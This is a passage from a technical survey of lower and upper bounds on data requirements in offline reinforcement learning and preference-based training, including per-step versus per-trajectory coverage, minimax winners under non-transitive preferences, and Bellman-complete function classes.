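This arrangement makes the choice rare in the data and increases the reward lost by choosing wrongly. Each visit to a decision state lasts one step, while the waiting and the consequences take up about as many steps as the effective horizon, so the best policy's occupancy of each decision state is only of order (1 − γ)/S. With γ = 0.99, 25 copies, C = 10 and a million records, the data contain only 10 to 40 records of the uncertain action in each copy. With 40 records, a gap of 0.06 is about as hard to detect as it was in the 25-state example. But reaching the good state instead of the bad one is now worth about 50 in discounted reward, so the wrong choice loses about 3 from that point on instead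 of 0.06.

These two effects together give the cube of the horizon. Each copy has on the order of N(1 − γ)/(SC) useful records, so the learner can't detect gaps below order √(SC/((1 − γ)N)). The loss from a mistake is the gap times a factor of order 1/(1 − γ), which makes the loss of order √(SC/((1 − γ)³N)).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the imitation term for a different reason. In the construction behind this term, a right action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a newly drawn state, while a wrong action leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. A learner that has copied an expert meets unfamiliar states at a rate of order S/N per step. It has about 1/(1 − γ) steps in which to make an irreversible mistake, and an early one loses a total reward of about 1/(1 − γ). With a 0.18% chance of such a mistake at every step, as in the example with 10,000 records, the chance of making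 one within 100 steps is about 16%.

The main term implies that keeping the average loss to at most ε requires on the order of SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) records. For a fixed ε, increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 100 therefore requires a thousand times as much data. The maximum total reward also grows tenfold, so if the allowed loss is instead 1% of that maximum, the data requirement grows only tenfold.

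### Algorithms that reach the limit

The pessimistic algorithm for MDPs estimates each action's value from its immediate reward and the estimated values of the states it leads to. It subtracts a penalty for scarce data, then repeats the calculation with the new values until they converge. The version by Rashidinejad and colleagues needs 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data as the lower bound requires, which is 10,000 times as much when γ = 0.99. It splits the dataset so that each repetition uses fresh records, and its penalty does not account for how much the value of the next state varies.

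In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) removed this factor by reusing all the records in every repetition and basing the penalty on the estimated variance. Their guarantee holds for every target loss up to the maximum 1/(1 − γ). Some earlier methods reached the best rate only with very large datasets. For processes of H steps, one of them needed on the order of H⁹SC records, or about a billion times SC when H is 10.

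Li and colleagues also replace C with a smaller number, the clipped coefficient:

C_clip = the largest value of min{d*(s, a), 1/S}/μ(s, a).

The cap matters when the best policy spends much of its time in a few states. Suppose there are 100 states, and the best policy has an occupancy of 0.9 in one of them and spreads the rest evenly. In the data, 9% of records show the right action in the main state, and the other 91% are spread evenly over the right actions elsewhere. Then C is 0.9/0.09 = 10, while C_clip is about 0.11, so the factor SC in the sample size is 1,000, but SC_clip is 11. The smaller factor makes sense because 9% of a large dataset is plenty for learning one state, however often the policy uses it. Li and colleagues caution that values of C_clip this small require a best policy concentrated on very few states, and that real data often lack this structure. In the 25-state example,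 each state has probability exactly 1/25, so the cap changes nothing.

Their matching lower bound needs only two MDPs. If the data contain at most on the order of SC_clip/((1 − γ)³ε²) records, every algorithm has at least a one-in-eight chance of losing more than ε on one of the two. No copies are needed because the cap lets the best action in a single important state have a frequency as low as 1/(S × C_clip) in the data, so that state can now be as badly covered as the whole family of copies.

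Li and colleagues give constants of about 3 million in the upper bound and 1/25,088 in the lower bound, so the two sample sizes differ by a factor of about 76 billion, ignoring logarithmic factors. They describe both constants as conservative, and the true gap may be much smaller. The theorems show how the data requirement scales, but not how many records a particular problem needs.

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for the ordinary coefficient C and show that the algorithm of Li and colleagues matches it. If N is below order SC/((1 − γ)³ε²), every algorithm loses more than ε with probability at least 1/4 on some MDP in their class. Their construction makes states rare instead of actions. The data-collecting policy chooses both actions equally often, but only 1/C of its records come from the states where the choice matters, and the learned policy must start in those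 states. In each of them, both actions give a reward of 1 per step, but one is slightly more likely to keep the process there. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the probabilities of staying for another step are 0.9923 and 0.9877. A dataset can therefore be as uninformative when it rarely includes an important prompt as when it rarely includes the best response to a common one.

The comparison between these bounds remains open when C is only slightly above 1. In that case, the MDP lower bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues depends on C − 1, while the algorithms' guarantees depend on C or C_clip. In a contextual bandit, the difference in penalties is enough to make the algorithm choose an action with far more records than the others. In an MDP, the comparison also includes the estimated values of later states, so a rarely recorded action can still look better, and the bandit proof does not carry over.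 Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm achieves the dependence on C − 1, and they show that a variant does so in a three-step example.

Some processes end after a fixed number of steps H instead of discounting later rewards. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and credit its lower bound, of order H⁴SC/ε² records, to Xie and colleagues (2021). The fourth power replaces the third because the transition probabilities may change from step to step, so each state must be learned separately at every step. The simpler of their two algorithms needs H⁶SC/ε² records. The other reduces the noise in its estimates and matches the lower bound when ε is at most 1/H, without estimating the transition probabilities.

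The table below gives the bounds as losses, omitting constants, logarithms and caps. The discounted bounds assume independent records, while the fixed-length bound assumes independent episodes. All of them allow states to be unrelated, whereas linear MDPs connect states through shared features.

| Setting | Lower bound on the loss | Main conditions | Matching algorithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
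| Bandit | √(C/N) | C ≥ 2 | Pessimistic choice | Rashidinejad and colleagues |
| Bandit | Exponentially small in N | 1 < C < 2 | Most common action, with a slower exponential | Rashidinejad and colleagues |
| Contextual bandit | √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N | C ≥ 1, S ≥ 2 | Pessimistic choice in each state | Rashidinejad and colleagues |
| Discounted MDP | √(S(C − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) | C ≥ 1, γ ≥ 1/2 | Pessimistic value iteration when C is well above 1; open when C is slightly above 1 | Rashidinejad and colleagues |
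| Discounted MDP, clipped | √(SC_clip/((1 − γ)³N)) | S ≥ 2, C_clip ≥ 8γ/S, γ ≥ 2/3, ε ≤ 1/(42(1 − γ)) | Pessimistic value iteration | Li and colleagues |
| Discounted MDP | √(SC/((1 − γ)³N)) | S > 12, C > 2, γ ≥ 2/3, ε ≤ 1/(672(1 − γ)) | Pessimistic value iteration | Chen and colleagues |
| MDP with H steps | √(H⁴SC/N) | Transitions may differ at each step | Pessimistic Q-learning with noise reduction, for ε ≤ 1/H | Shi and colleagues |

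## What changes when people compare whole trajectories?

The bounds for Markov decision processes assume that every action in the dataset has a score. A preference label instead compares two trajectories, each the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, such as proving a theorem or stacking blocks with a robot. The label depends only on the trajectories' total rewards, so it doesn't show the learner which steps earned the reward.

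When each action has its own score, different trajectories can cover different parts of a good policy. If one trajectory shows the right first step and another shows the right second step, the learner can combine them, even if no trajectory contains both. When labels apply only to whole trajectories, whether this still works depends on how the reference policy chose its actions.

### Covering the steps and covering the sequence

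Suppose every trajectory has H steps. The per-step coverage coefficient compares the occupancies of the comparator and the data at one step at a time:

C_step = the largest value of d_h(s, a)/μ_h(s, a) over all steps h, states s and actions a.

Here d_h(s, a) and μ_h(s, a) are the probabilities of that state and action at step h, under the comparator and in the data. The per-trajectory coefficient compares the probabilities of whole trajectories τ:

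C_traj = the largest value of d(τ)/μ(τ).

The lower bound of order √(C/n) for preference data treats each response as a single unit, so its C is C_traj.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, point out that C_step can never exceed C_traj. The probability of taking an action in a state is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that do so, and the ratio of two such sums can't be larger than the largest ratio between their terms. But C_traj can be far larger than C_step. Suppose there is only one state, the reference policy chooses action a1 or a2 with equal probability at every step, and the comparator always chooses a1:

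| Steps | C_step | C_traj |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |

If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we set all constants to 1, a guarantee of √(C_traj/n) for 20 steps is uninformative until the dataset has more than a million comparisons. With C_step in place of C_traj, a few hundred comparisons would be enough for a useful guarantee.

### Two reward functions that agree on all the data

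Zhan and colleagues proved that a small C_step isn't enough in general. Their hard instance has one state, two steps and two actions. Half the trajectories in the data are a1 followed by a2, and the other half are the reverse. In one problem, a1 earns a reward of 1 at either step and a2 earns nothing. In the other problem, these rewards are swapped.

| Actions | Share of the data | Total reward if a1 is better | Total reward if a2 is better |
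|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a1, a2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| a2, a1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| a2, a2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so C_step is 2 for the best policy in both problems. C_traj is infinite because neither of the best sequences appears in the data.

Both trajectories in every comparison have total reward 1, so every label is a fair coin flip in both problems, and the learner can't tell the problems apart. Suppose its policy chooses a1 an average of k times in two steps. It earns k if a1 is better and 2 − k if a2 is better, while the best policy earns 2 in each case, so the losses are 2 − k and k. These sum to 2 for every k, so the learner loses at least 1 of a possible 2 on one of the problems, however many comparisons it has. Zhan and colleagues state this bound as 1/2, but their instance gives 1. This pair of problems can't give a larger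 bound, since a policy that plays a1 and then a2 loses exactly 1 in both.

The same instance works for longer trajectories if the earlier steps earn no reward. For C_step between 1 and 2, Zhan and colleagues again add a safe state and get a bound of order C_step − 1. Unlike the bound of order √(C/n), this bound doesn't shrink as n grows.

The information is lost because each label depends only on the sum of the two rewards, not because the labels are binary. Even if the dataset recorded the exact total reward of every trajectory, every entry would be 1 in both problems. A single trajectory with a separate score for each step would be enough to tell the problems apart.

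People could also compare single actions rather than whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues study labellers who look at one state and choose between two actions, judging each by the total reward it would lead to if every later choice were the best one. In the example, these labellers would prefer the better action 73% of the time at either step, so the learner could soon identify it. The guarantee for such labels needs only a per-step form of coverage, but it also assumes that the best action is rarely just slightly better than another and that the data include a range of alternative actions in the states the best policy visits. The labeller's task is less natural, though, because it requires imagining the best possible continuation after each action.

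### Correlated actions

Zhan and colleagues conclude that per-step coverage can't replace per-trajectory coverage without additional assumptions, for example about the structure of the rewards. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) nevertheless prove a guarantee for trajectory comparisons that depends on C_step. Both papers allow rewards that add up over the steps, but Ren and Xie assume that the data came from a Markov policy, which chooses each action using only the current state and the step number.

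The data in the hard instance violate this assumption. There is only one state, so a Markov policy would have to choose the second action independently of the first, but in the data the second action is always the opposite of the first. The instance can meet Ren and Xie's other main conditions, since the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, both trajectories in a pair come from the same distribution, and the learner knows that one of two reward functions is correct.

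We can test whether the correlation is responsible by removing it and keeping everything else the same. If a Markov policy chooses a1 or a2 with equal probability at each step, C_step is still 2, but all four sequences appear equally often, and five eighths of the comparisons are between trajectories with different total rewards. The better trajectory wins 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. With 50 comparisons, a learner that picks the reward function under which the labels are more probable is wrong less than 0.3% of the time, whereas with the correlated data it would still be wrong half the time after 50 million comparisons.

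Mixing trajectories from two Markov policies can produce the correlated data. If one policy always plays a1 and then a2, and the other always plays a2 and then a1, pooling equal numbers of their trajectories gives exactly the hard dataset. So the assumption can fail for a mixed dataset even when every contributing policy is Markov.

### Why Markov data prevent harmful cancellation

Suppose a learner fits a reward function to whole-trajectory scores, and let g(s, a) be its error on each action. If the fit is good, the errors add up to nearly zero along most trajectories in the data. With comparisons instead of scores, the sums need only be nearly equal across those trajectories. The individual errors may still be large, because an error of +1 at one step can cancel an error of −1 at another. The learner can go wrong when errors cancel in the data but not under the comparator. In the hard instance,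 a learner that wrongly ranks a2 above a1 has an error of −1 on a1 and +1 on a2. These errors cancel on both trajectories in the data but add up to −2 on the best sequence.

Jia and colleagues prove a lemma that limits this kind of cancellation when the data come from a Markov policy. Their proof uses the fact that, given the state in the middle of a trajectory, the steps before it are independent of the steps after it. If the total error before that state varied between trajectories, the later errors could not offset the variation, and the total over the whole trajectory would vary too. So if errors nearly cancel over whole trajectories, then for any state that appears often in the data, the errors before it must add up to nearly the same number whichever route led there, and the errors after it must add up to nearly minus that number.

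Errors with this structure also cancel for a comparator that passes through the same states. For example, a learner might overestimate the reward of every action by 0.3 at step 1 and underestimate it by 0.3 at step 2. It would get every individual reward wrong but still rank all policies correctly.

The comparator may also visit states where the errors don't have this structure, but these states are rare, and the comparator visits them at most C_step times as often as they appear in the data. The proof adds up the probability of visiting them over the H steps, whereas C_traj is the product of the ratios in the one-state example above. According to the lemma, the comparator's average squared total error is at most of order H³ × C_step times the average in the data.

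Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the proof and reduced the power of H. Ren and Xie use a version of their result for the average error. If G is the total error along a trajectory, then

(E_π[G])² ≤ H × C_step × E_data[G²].

If there is only one state at each step, a few lines are enough to prove this. A Markov policy makes independent choices in that case, so the variances of the errors at the separate steps add up to the variance of G. At each step, switching from the data to the comparator changes the average error by at most √((C_step − 1) × the variance at that step). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the changes at all H steps add up to at most √(H(C_step − 1) × the variance of G). Including the average error that was already there in the data gives

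(E_π[G])² ≤ (1 + H(C_step − 1)) × E_data[G²],

and the factor in front is never more than H × C_step.

In the 20-step example with independent choices, errors of −1 on a1 and +1 on a2 give E_data[G²] = 20, while the comparator's squared total error is (−20)² = 400. The ratio of the second to the first is 20, the bound is 40, and C_traj is about a million. In the correlated two-step instance, the left side of the inequality is 4 and the right side is 0, so the lemma would be false without the Markov assumption.

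### What a single label per trajectory costs

Jia and colleagues use their lemma to turn whole-trajectory scores into estimated rewards for individual steps, which a standard offline algorithm can use. They extend the reward estimates to comparisons, but without pessimism the guarantee requires C_step to be small for both the learned policy and the comparator.

Ren and Xie's algorithm is pessimistic, so it needs coverage only of the best policy in its class. It alternates between two operations. It first looks for a reward function and a value function that make the current policy look poor relative to the data, with penalties for contradicting the labels or each other. It then shifts the policy towards the actions that this value function rates highest. For whole-trajectory scores, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the final loss is at most of order

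H²√(C_step/n).

This requires realizability and a class of value functions that is rich enough for the algorithm's calculations.

For comparisons, Ren and Xie change only the part of their method that fits the labels. The guarantee keeps the same leading term, multiplied by constants from the Bradley–Terry model. They treat these constants as fixed, but the constants may be very large for long trajectories, because total rewards can differ by as much as H and the logistic curve is almost flat at large differences. Its slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 but about 0.00005 at a difference of 10. Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons makes this dependence explicit with a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7.4 for V = 1 and 485 million for V = 10. So H² is probably not the full dependence on the number of steps when people compare trajectories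 and the reward scale is unchanged.

For scores, Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound. When H is large enough and n is at least 64H², every algorithm has an expected loss of at least order H²/√n on some problem with C_step at most 2. These problems are chains with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so only the rewards are unknown.

A rough calculation gives the same order. Suppose each step has two actions, one better than the other by x, and each trajectory gets a score of either 0 or H, with an average equal to its total reward. Changing one action changes the probability of a score of H by x/H, so the learner can't detect gaps smaller than about H/√n. If it gets a fixed share of the H choices wrong, and each mistake loses about H/√n, the total loss is of order H²/√n. If the data instead scored each step separately as 0 or 1, the learner could detect gaps of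 order 1/√n, and the total loss would be of order H/√n. With 10 steps, 10,000 trajectories and constants set to 1, the two losses are 1 and 0.1.

The lower bound implies that reducing the loss to ε can require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. Xie and colleagues (2021) showed that H³/ε² trajectories are necessary with per-step scores, and Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one label. (The H⁴ in the earlier bound for fixed-length processes counts individual records, and each trajectory contains H of them.) But the H³ bound comes from problems with uncertain transitions. On the simple chain, the rough calculation gives only H²/ε² trajectories with per-step scores, so comparing whole trajectories there requires H² times as much data, or 100 times as much for 10 steps.

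Ren and Xie describe their upper and lower bounds as matching, including in the dependence on coverage. But C_step is at most 2 throughout the lower bound, so the bound doesn't show that the loss must grow with C_step when trajectories are long. The bounds also match only if logarithmic factors are ignored, including the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. If either action can be the better one at each step of the chain, there are 2^H candidates and this logarithm is about 0.69H. Including it leaves a gap of order √H between the upper and lower bounds on the loss. Ren and Xie prove only the upper bound for comparisons.

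### When the state is the whole text so far

A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yuan and colleagues define the state as the prompt together with all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. Every language model is then a Markov policy, because the state contains everything that the choice of next token could depend on. The Markov assumption also holds for responses pooled from several models, since some single next-token policy has the same distribution over responses as the mixture.

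The same definition also removes the advantage of per-step coverage. At the last step, the state contains the prompt x and every token except the last, and the action supplies the last one. Together they are the whole response y. The coverage ratio at that step is therefore

π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x),

which is the ratio for the whole response. This makes C_step at least as large as C_traj, and since it can't be larger, the two are equal. For responses of different lengths, we can pad the shorter ones with a blank token.

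The hard instance illustrates the trade-off. If the state records only the step number, C_step is 2, but the data are not Markov, so Ren and Xie's guarantee doesn't apply. If the state also includes the first action, the data become Markov, because the rule "do the opposite of the first action" now depends only on the current state. But the data never contain a1 in the state that follows a1, so C_step becomes infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

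C can be large for whole responses even when the comparator and the reference policy differ only slightly at each token. If the comparator is 1.1 times as likely as the reference policy to choose each token of a 100-token response, given the text before it, then C is at least 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

Jia and colleagues analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Their bound for DPO depends on per-step coverage, but they note that at the token level this is essentially the same as trajectory coverage. They expect a real improvement in settings like robotics, where many different histories can lead to the same state. Replacing the full text with a shorter summary could bring the same improvement to a language model, but only if the summary contained everything about the earlier text that affects the reference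 policy's next token and the later rewards.

### When every step has to succeed

These guarantees assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. In some tasks, a single failure ruins the whole attempt, as an invalid step ruins a proof. Ren and Xie model such tasks by giving each action a reward of 1 or 0 and multiplying the rewards, so a trajectory has a total reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise.

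A combination lock shows why this is much harder. At each of H steps, one of two actions is right, and the reference policy chooses between them with equal probability. The data are Markov and C_step is 2. But only one trajectory in 2^H opens the lock, and each failure rules out just one combination. Ren and Xie prove that, with n trajectories labelled by their outcomes, every learner has an expected loss of at least

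¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H))

on some problem of this kind, where the best policy earns 1. To get the loss below 1/8, a learner needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 256 for 10 steps, about 262,000 for 20 and about 268 million for 30. If the dataset marked each step separately, one trajectory would reveal the full combination, because whenever an action is wrong the other one must be right.

The change-of-measure lemma doesn't help, because it applies to errors that add up. Two combinations that differ at every step give the same label to all but two of the 2^H possible trajectories. Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient κ, which compares how much two reward functions differ at individual steps with how much their outcomes differ over whole trajectories. For the lock, κ is at least H × 2^(H−1), or about 10 million with 20 steps. They prove that learning takes only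 a polynomial amount of data if κ and a second coefficient, for information lost in the value calculations, are both moderate and the outcome rule has a suitable step-by-step form.

A large κ doesn't always mean that a problem is hard. It can be infinite even for ordinary sums, because moving a constant amount of reward from one step to another changes the individual rewards without changing any total. Ren and Xie's guarantee for sums doesn't depend on κ, since a learner that assigns reward to the wrong steps in this way still ranks all policies correctly. With the lock, however, a learner that mistakes one combination for another chooses a policy that earns nothing.

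For a language model, the coverage coefficient would already reflect the difficulty of the lock. If the state is the whole text so far and only one response of H tokens is correct, a reference policy that gets each token right half the time produces that response with probability 2^(−H), so C for the best policy is 2^H instead of 2.

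## When is good coverage of the best policy still not enough?

In every hard instance so far, the data contained too little about something the best policy does: a rare response, a rare state or, under per-step coverage, a sequence that never appeared. Learning can also fail when the data cover the best policy well, with a coverage coefficient of about 2. Huang and colleagues prove this for preferences that no reward function can describe. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves it for problems with several steps, where the learner searches a small set of candidate value functions.

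### Preferences without a reward function

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single reward, so it implies that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they also tend to prefer A to C. Groups of people can violate this even when each person is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A randomly chosen labeller then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no assignment of rewards can produce it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when preferences are drawn at random and the number of labellers is fixed, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

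Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, add that Bradley–Terry reward models predict only about 70% of labels in practice. This is weak evidence against the model, because labels would be just as unpredictable if Bradley–Terry were exactly right and the two responses' rewards typically differed by 0.85. Their experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a model that directly predicts the preference for each pair, both starting from Gemma-2B-it and using the same data. The direct model was right 80.7% of the time on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark, compared with 74.2% for the reward model, and the two were about equal on chat.

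When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so the learner usually aims for the minimax winner, the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival policy is as high as possible. Its lowest win rate is always 50%, because every policy ties with itself and some policy never does worse than a tie. In the example, the minimax winner gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

The duality gap measures how far a learned policy π̂ is from being a minimax winner. Let ℓ(π, π′) be the probability that π beats π′ minus the probability that it loses. The duality gap is

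max over π of ℓ(π, π̂) − min over π of ℓ(π̂, π).

Swapping the two policies reverses the sign of ℓ, so the two parts of the gap are equal. If the strongest rival beats π̂ with probability w, the gap is 4(w − 1/2), which ranges from 0 to 2. In the cycle, a policy that always gives A loses to C with probability 2/3, so its gap is 4(2/3 − 1/2) = 2/3.

### A rival that the data never show

Huang and colleagues' hard instance has one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. Any two of a, b and c tie, meaning that each wins half the time. Two problems differ only in how these responses fare against d:

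| Response | Chance of beating d in problem 1 | Chance of beating d in problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0% |
| b | 0% | 50% |
| c | 100% | 0% |

Always giving *a* is a minimax winner in problem 1 because *a* never does worse than a tie, and always giving *b* is one in problem 2 for the same reason. The reference policy gives *a* and *b* half the time each, so both winners have C = 2. But *d* never appears in the data, and every label is a fair coin flip in both problems. Even a learner that knows one of these two preference models is correct can't find out which.

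If it chooses a, its gap is 0 in problem 1 and 2 in problem 2, where d always beats it. Choosing b has the opposite result. To see what mixing can achieve, suppose the learner gives the four responses with probabilities p_a, p_b, p_c and p_d. Its gaps are

problem 1: 2 × max{p_d, p_b − p_c, 0}

problem 2: 2 × (p_a + p_c).

The larger of p_d and p_b − p_c is at least their average, so the gap in problem 1 is at least p_d + p_b − p_c. Adding the gap in problem 2 gives a total of at least 1 + p_a, which is at least 1 for every policy. The datasets have the same distribution in both problems, so every algorithm has an expected gap of at least 1/2 in one of the two problems, no matter how many comparisons it has.

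Huang and colleagues state the bound as 1/8 because they use looser inequalities. For this pair of problems, the exact limit is 1/2, which a policy reaches in both by giving b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each. A gap of 1/2 means some rival wins 62.5% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an unseen response couldn't cause this trouble. Since a and b tie, they would have equal rewards and d would fare equally well against both, so the choice between a and b wouldn't matter. If d were better than both, the best policy would always give d and would have infinite C, so a class of problems with C at most 2 would exclude this case. Without a reward function, the learner can't infer from a tie between a and b how either would do against d. A minimax winner has to hold up against every rival, including those that appear nowhere in the data, and its coverage doesn't measure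 how much information the data contain about these matchups.

The instance only needs responses that look equivalent in the data but can differ against another opponent. In problem 1, c beats d and d beats b, but b and c tie, so there is no strict cycle.

### Covering the winner's rivals

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, had found the same difficulty in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In their example, one player picks a row to make the payoff large, and the other picks a column to make it small:

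| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Down | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data include every combination except Down with Left. If the missing payoff is 0, the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching alone, is Up with Left. If the missing payoff is 1, the equilibrium is Down with Right. Each of these two combinations makes up a third of the data, yet every learner has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games. Huang and colleagues couldn't reuse this example because the players in a preference problem choose from the same responses, and the win rates of y against y′ and of y′ against y must sum to 1.

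Cui and Du prove that learning is possible if the data cover every combination in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. They call this unilateral concentration. With A and B actions for the two players, S states and H steps, their pessimistic algorithm has a gap of at most order √(C_uni × SABH³/n), ignoring logarithms, where C_uni is the largest coverage ratio over these combinations. They also call the condition necessary in a worst-case sense. Their example lacks only one required combination, so any weaker condition that allows such an omission also allows problems that no algorithm can solve. An algorithm may still succeed on a particular game whose data don't meet the condition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that covering only the equilibrium guarantees nothing, and adopts the same condition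 for preference data about several agents.

For a single language model trained on pairs of responses, *REBEL* (2024) writes the coefficient as the largest value of

[π_MW(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] × [π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)],

where π_MW is the minimax winner and π is any rival. This is much more demanding than it may look. The winner's largest ratio is never below 1 and the rival can be any policy, so C_uni is at least as large as the coefficient for all-policy coverage. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, if the one that makes up half the data is the winner, its own C is 2, but C_uni is nearly 4,000. Only about one comparison in 2,000 pits the winner against any particular rival.

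The coefficient in Ye and colleagues' pessimistic method can be smaller because it depends on how much the candidate preference models' predictions for a matchup differ, not only on how often the matchup appears. If their predictions about d can differ much only when their predictions about responses in the data also differ, the data provide indirect evidence about d. The coefficient still takes the worst case over all rivals.

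Huang and colleagues weaken the requirement in another way. They prove a guarantee for an iterative version of χPO, their pessimistic preference-training method, in which the duality gap is at most of order

subopt(π̂, C) + C/√n,

leaving out factors for the sizes of the classes and for a second, unlabelled sample of responses. Here subopt(π̂, C) is how much better the strongest rival does against the learned policy than the strongest rival whose coverage is within C. The bound holds for whichever C makes it smallest. It is therefore enough that some well-covered rival is nearly as strong as the strongest one. If the data contained a response e that fares like d against everything else, the learner could discover the danger of d by studying e.

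The hard instance has no such response. If the learner picks b in problem 1, d beats it every time, while a and c only tie with it. The subopt term is then 1 for every finite C, so the guarantee cannot give a useful bound. The guarantee also has a worse dependence on C than the Bradley–Terry guarantee, because its C/√n term requires on the order of C²/ε² comparisons instead of C/ε².

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) objects that unilateral coverage is circular, since checking whether the data are good enough to find the equilibrium requires knowing the equilibrium. The same objection applies to single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues' condition is a little easier to check because it concerns the policy the learner produced, but finding that policy's strongest rival still requires knowing the true preferences.

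*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that single-policy coverage is enough under general preferences when both the learned policy and its rivals are penalized for moving away from the reference policy. With this penalty, the target policy's probability for any response is at most e^η times the reference policy's, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The paper also excludes every policy that uses a response the reference policy never gives. In the hard instance, this rules out d and leaves only policies that tie with one another, so any of them counts as a winner. This guarantee is compatible with the impossibility result because it covers only penalized rivals, and a policy that is safe against those may still lose every time to d.

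*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) also studies penalized games and shows that the gap shrinks like 1/n for a learner that uses its estimates without adjusting them. The theorem still assumes unilateral coverage.

### Candidate value functions and Bellman completeness

Liu, Snyder and Wei study Markov decision processes with far too many states to learn one by one, using data that contain rewards instead of preferences. The difficulty they find does not come from rivals. The lower bounds for these processes grew with the number of states S because the states were unrelated. In practice, people hope to avoid this growth by searching a limited class of functions, such as those a neural network can represent.

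The functions here are candidates for Q\*(s, a), the total expected reward from taking action a in state s and making the best choices afterwards. Realizability means that the class contains the true Q\*. A second common assumption uses the Bellman operator T, which turns any candidate f into a new function:

(Tf)(s, a) = R(s, a) + the average of max f(s′, a′) over the next state s′.

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Applying T leaves the true Q\* unchanged, so the learner can test a candidate f by estimating Tf from the recorded rewards and next states and rejecting f if the estimate differs from it. The estimate is reliable only if the class used for fitting contains Tf. Bellman completeness assumes that it does for every candidate f.

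Earlier work had shown that realizability and Bellman completeness are enough when the data cover all policies. For linear function classes, they are also enough when the data cover only the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that covering the best policy isn't enough for general function classes, even for a class of only four functions.

### Four candidates and a million states

In their construction, the learner first chooses between actions u and v. One of them pays 0.5 on average and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 0.5 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. Every state in these groups has a single action, which pays nothing and leads to final state A or final state B, according to the group. There the learner makes one last choice:

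| Final state | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if x is the safer action | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| A, if y is the safer action | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, if x is the safer action | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| B, if y is the safer action | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy takes the action that leads to group B, then chooses z, earning 1.5 + Δ. The data-collecting policy chooses u and v equally often and always ends with z, so the best policy's coverage coefficient is at most 2.

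Both final states have an optimal value of exactly 1, so every state in the two groups does too. Q\* is uncertain only in which of u and v is better and which of x and y is safer, which gives four candidate functions. This class is also Bellman complete. Applying T to any candidate gives a function with the true rewards at the end, the value 1 in the middle, and the true first reward plus 1 at the start. That function is always one of the four.

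Under Q\*, the wrong first action is only Δ worse than the right one, because Q\* assumes optimal play afterwards. The data contain no information about x and y, so a learner that reaches final state A can either guess between them, which earns −0.5 on average, or choose z, which earns 0. The wrong first action therefore lowers its return by 1 + Δ instead of Δ.

To avoid this mistake, the learner can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. It can also try to learn where each action leads. The data consist of separate transitions, so one record might show that u led to state 48,210, and another that state 31,977 leads to final state A. Two such records are useful together only if they share a middle state. With a million middle states and 100 records of each kind, the expected number of matches is 0.01. With 1,000 of each kind it is 1, and a single match would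 settle the question. The four candidates don't help, because they assign the value 1 to every middle state.

For an expected loss of at most ε, the learner needs at least on the order of

(1/ε) × min{√S, 1/Δ²}

records. The factor 1/ε comes from an extra first step that leads to the hard part of the process with probability only 4ε. Leaving out that factor and setting constants to 1, the requirement is:

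| Number of states | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
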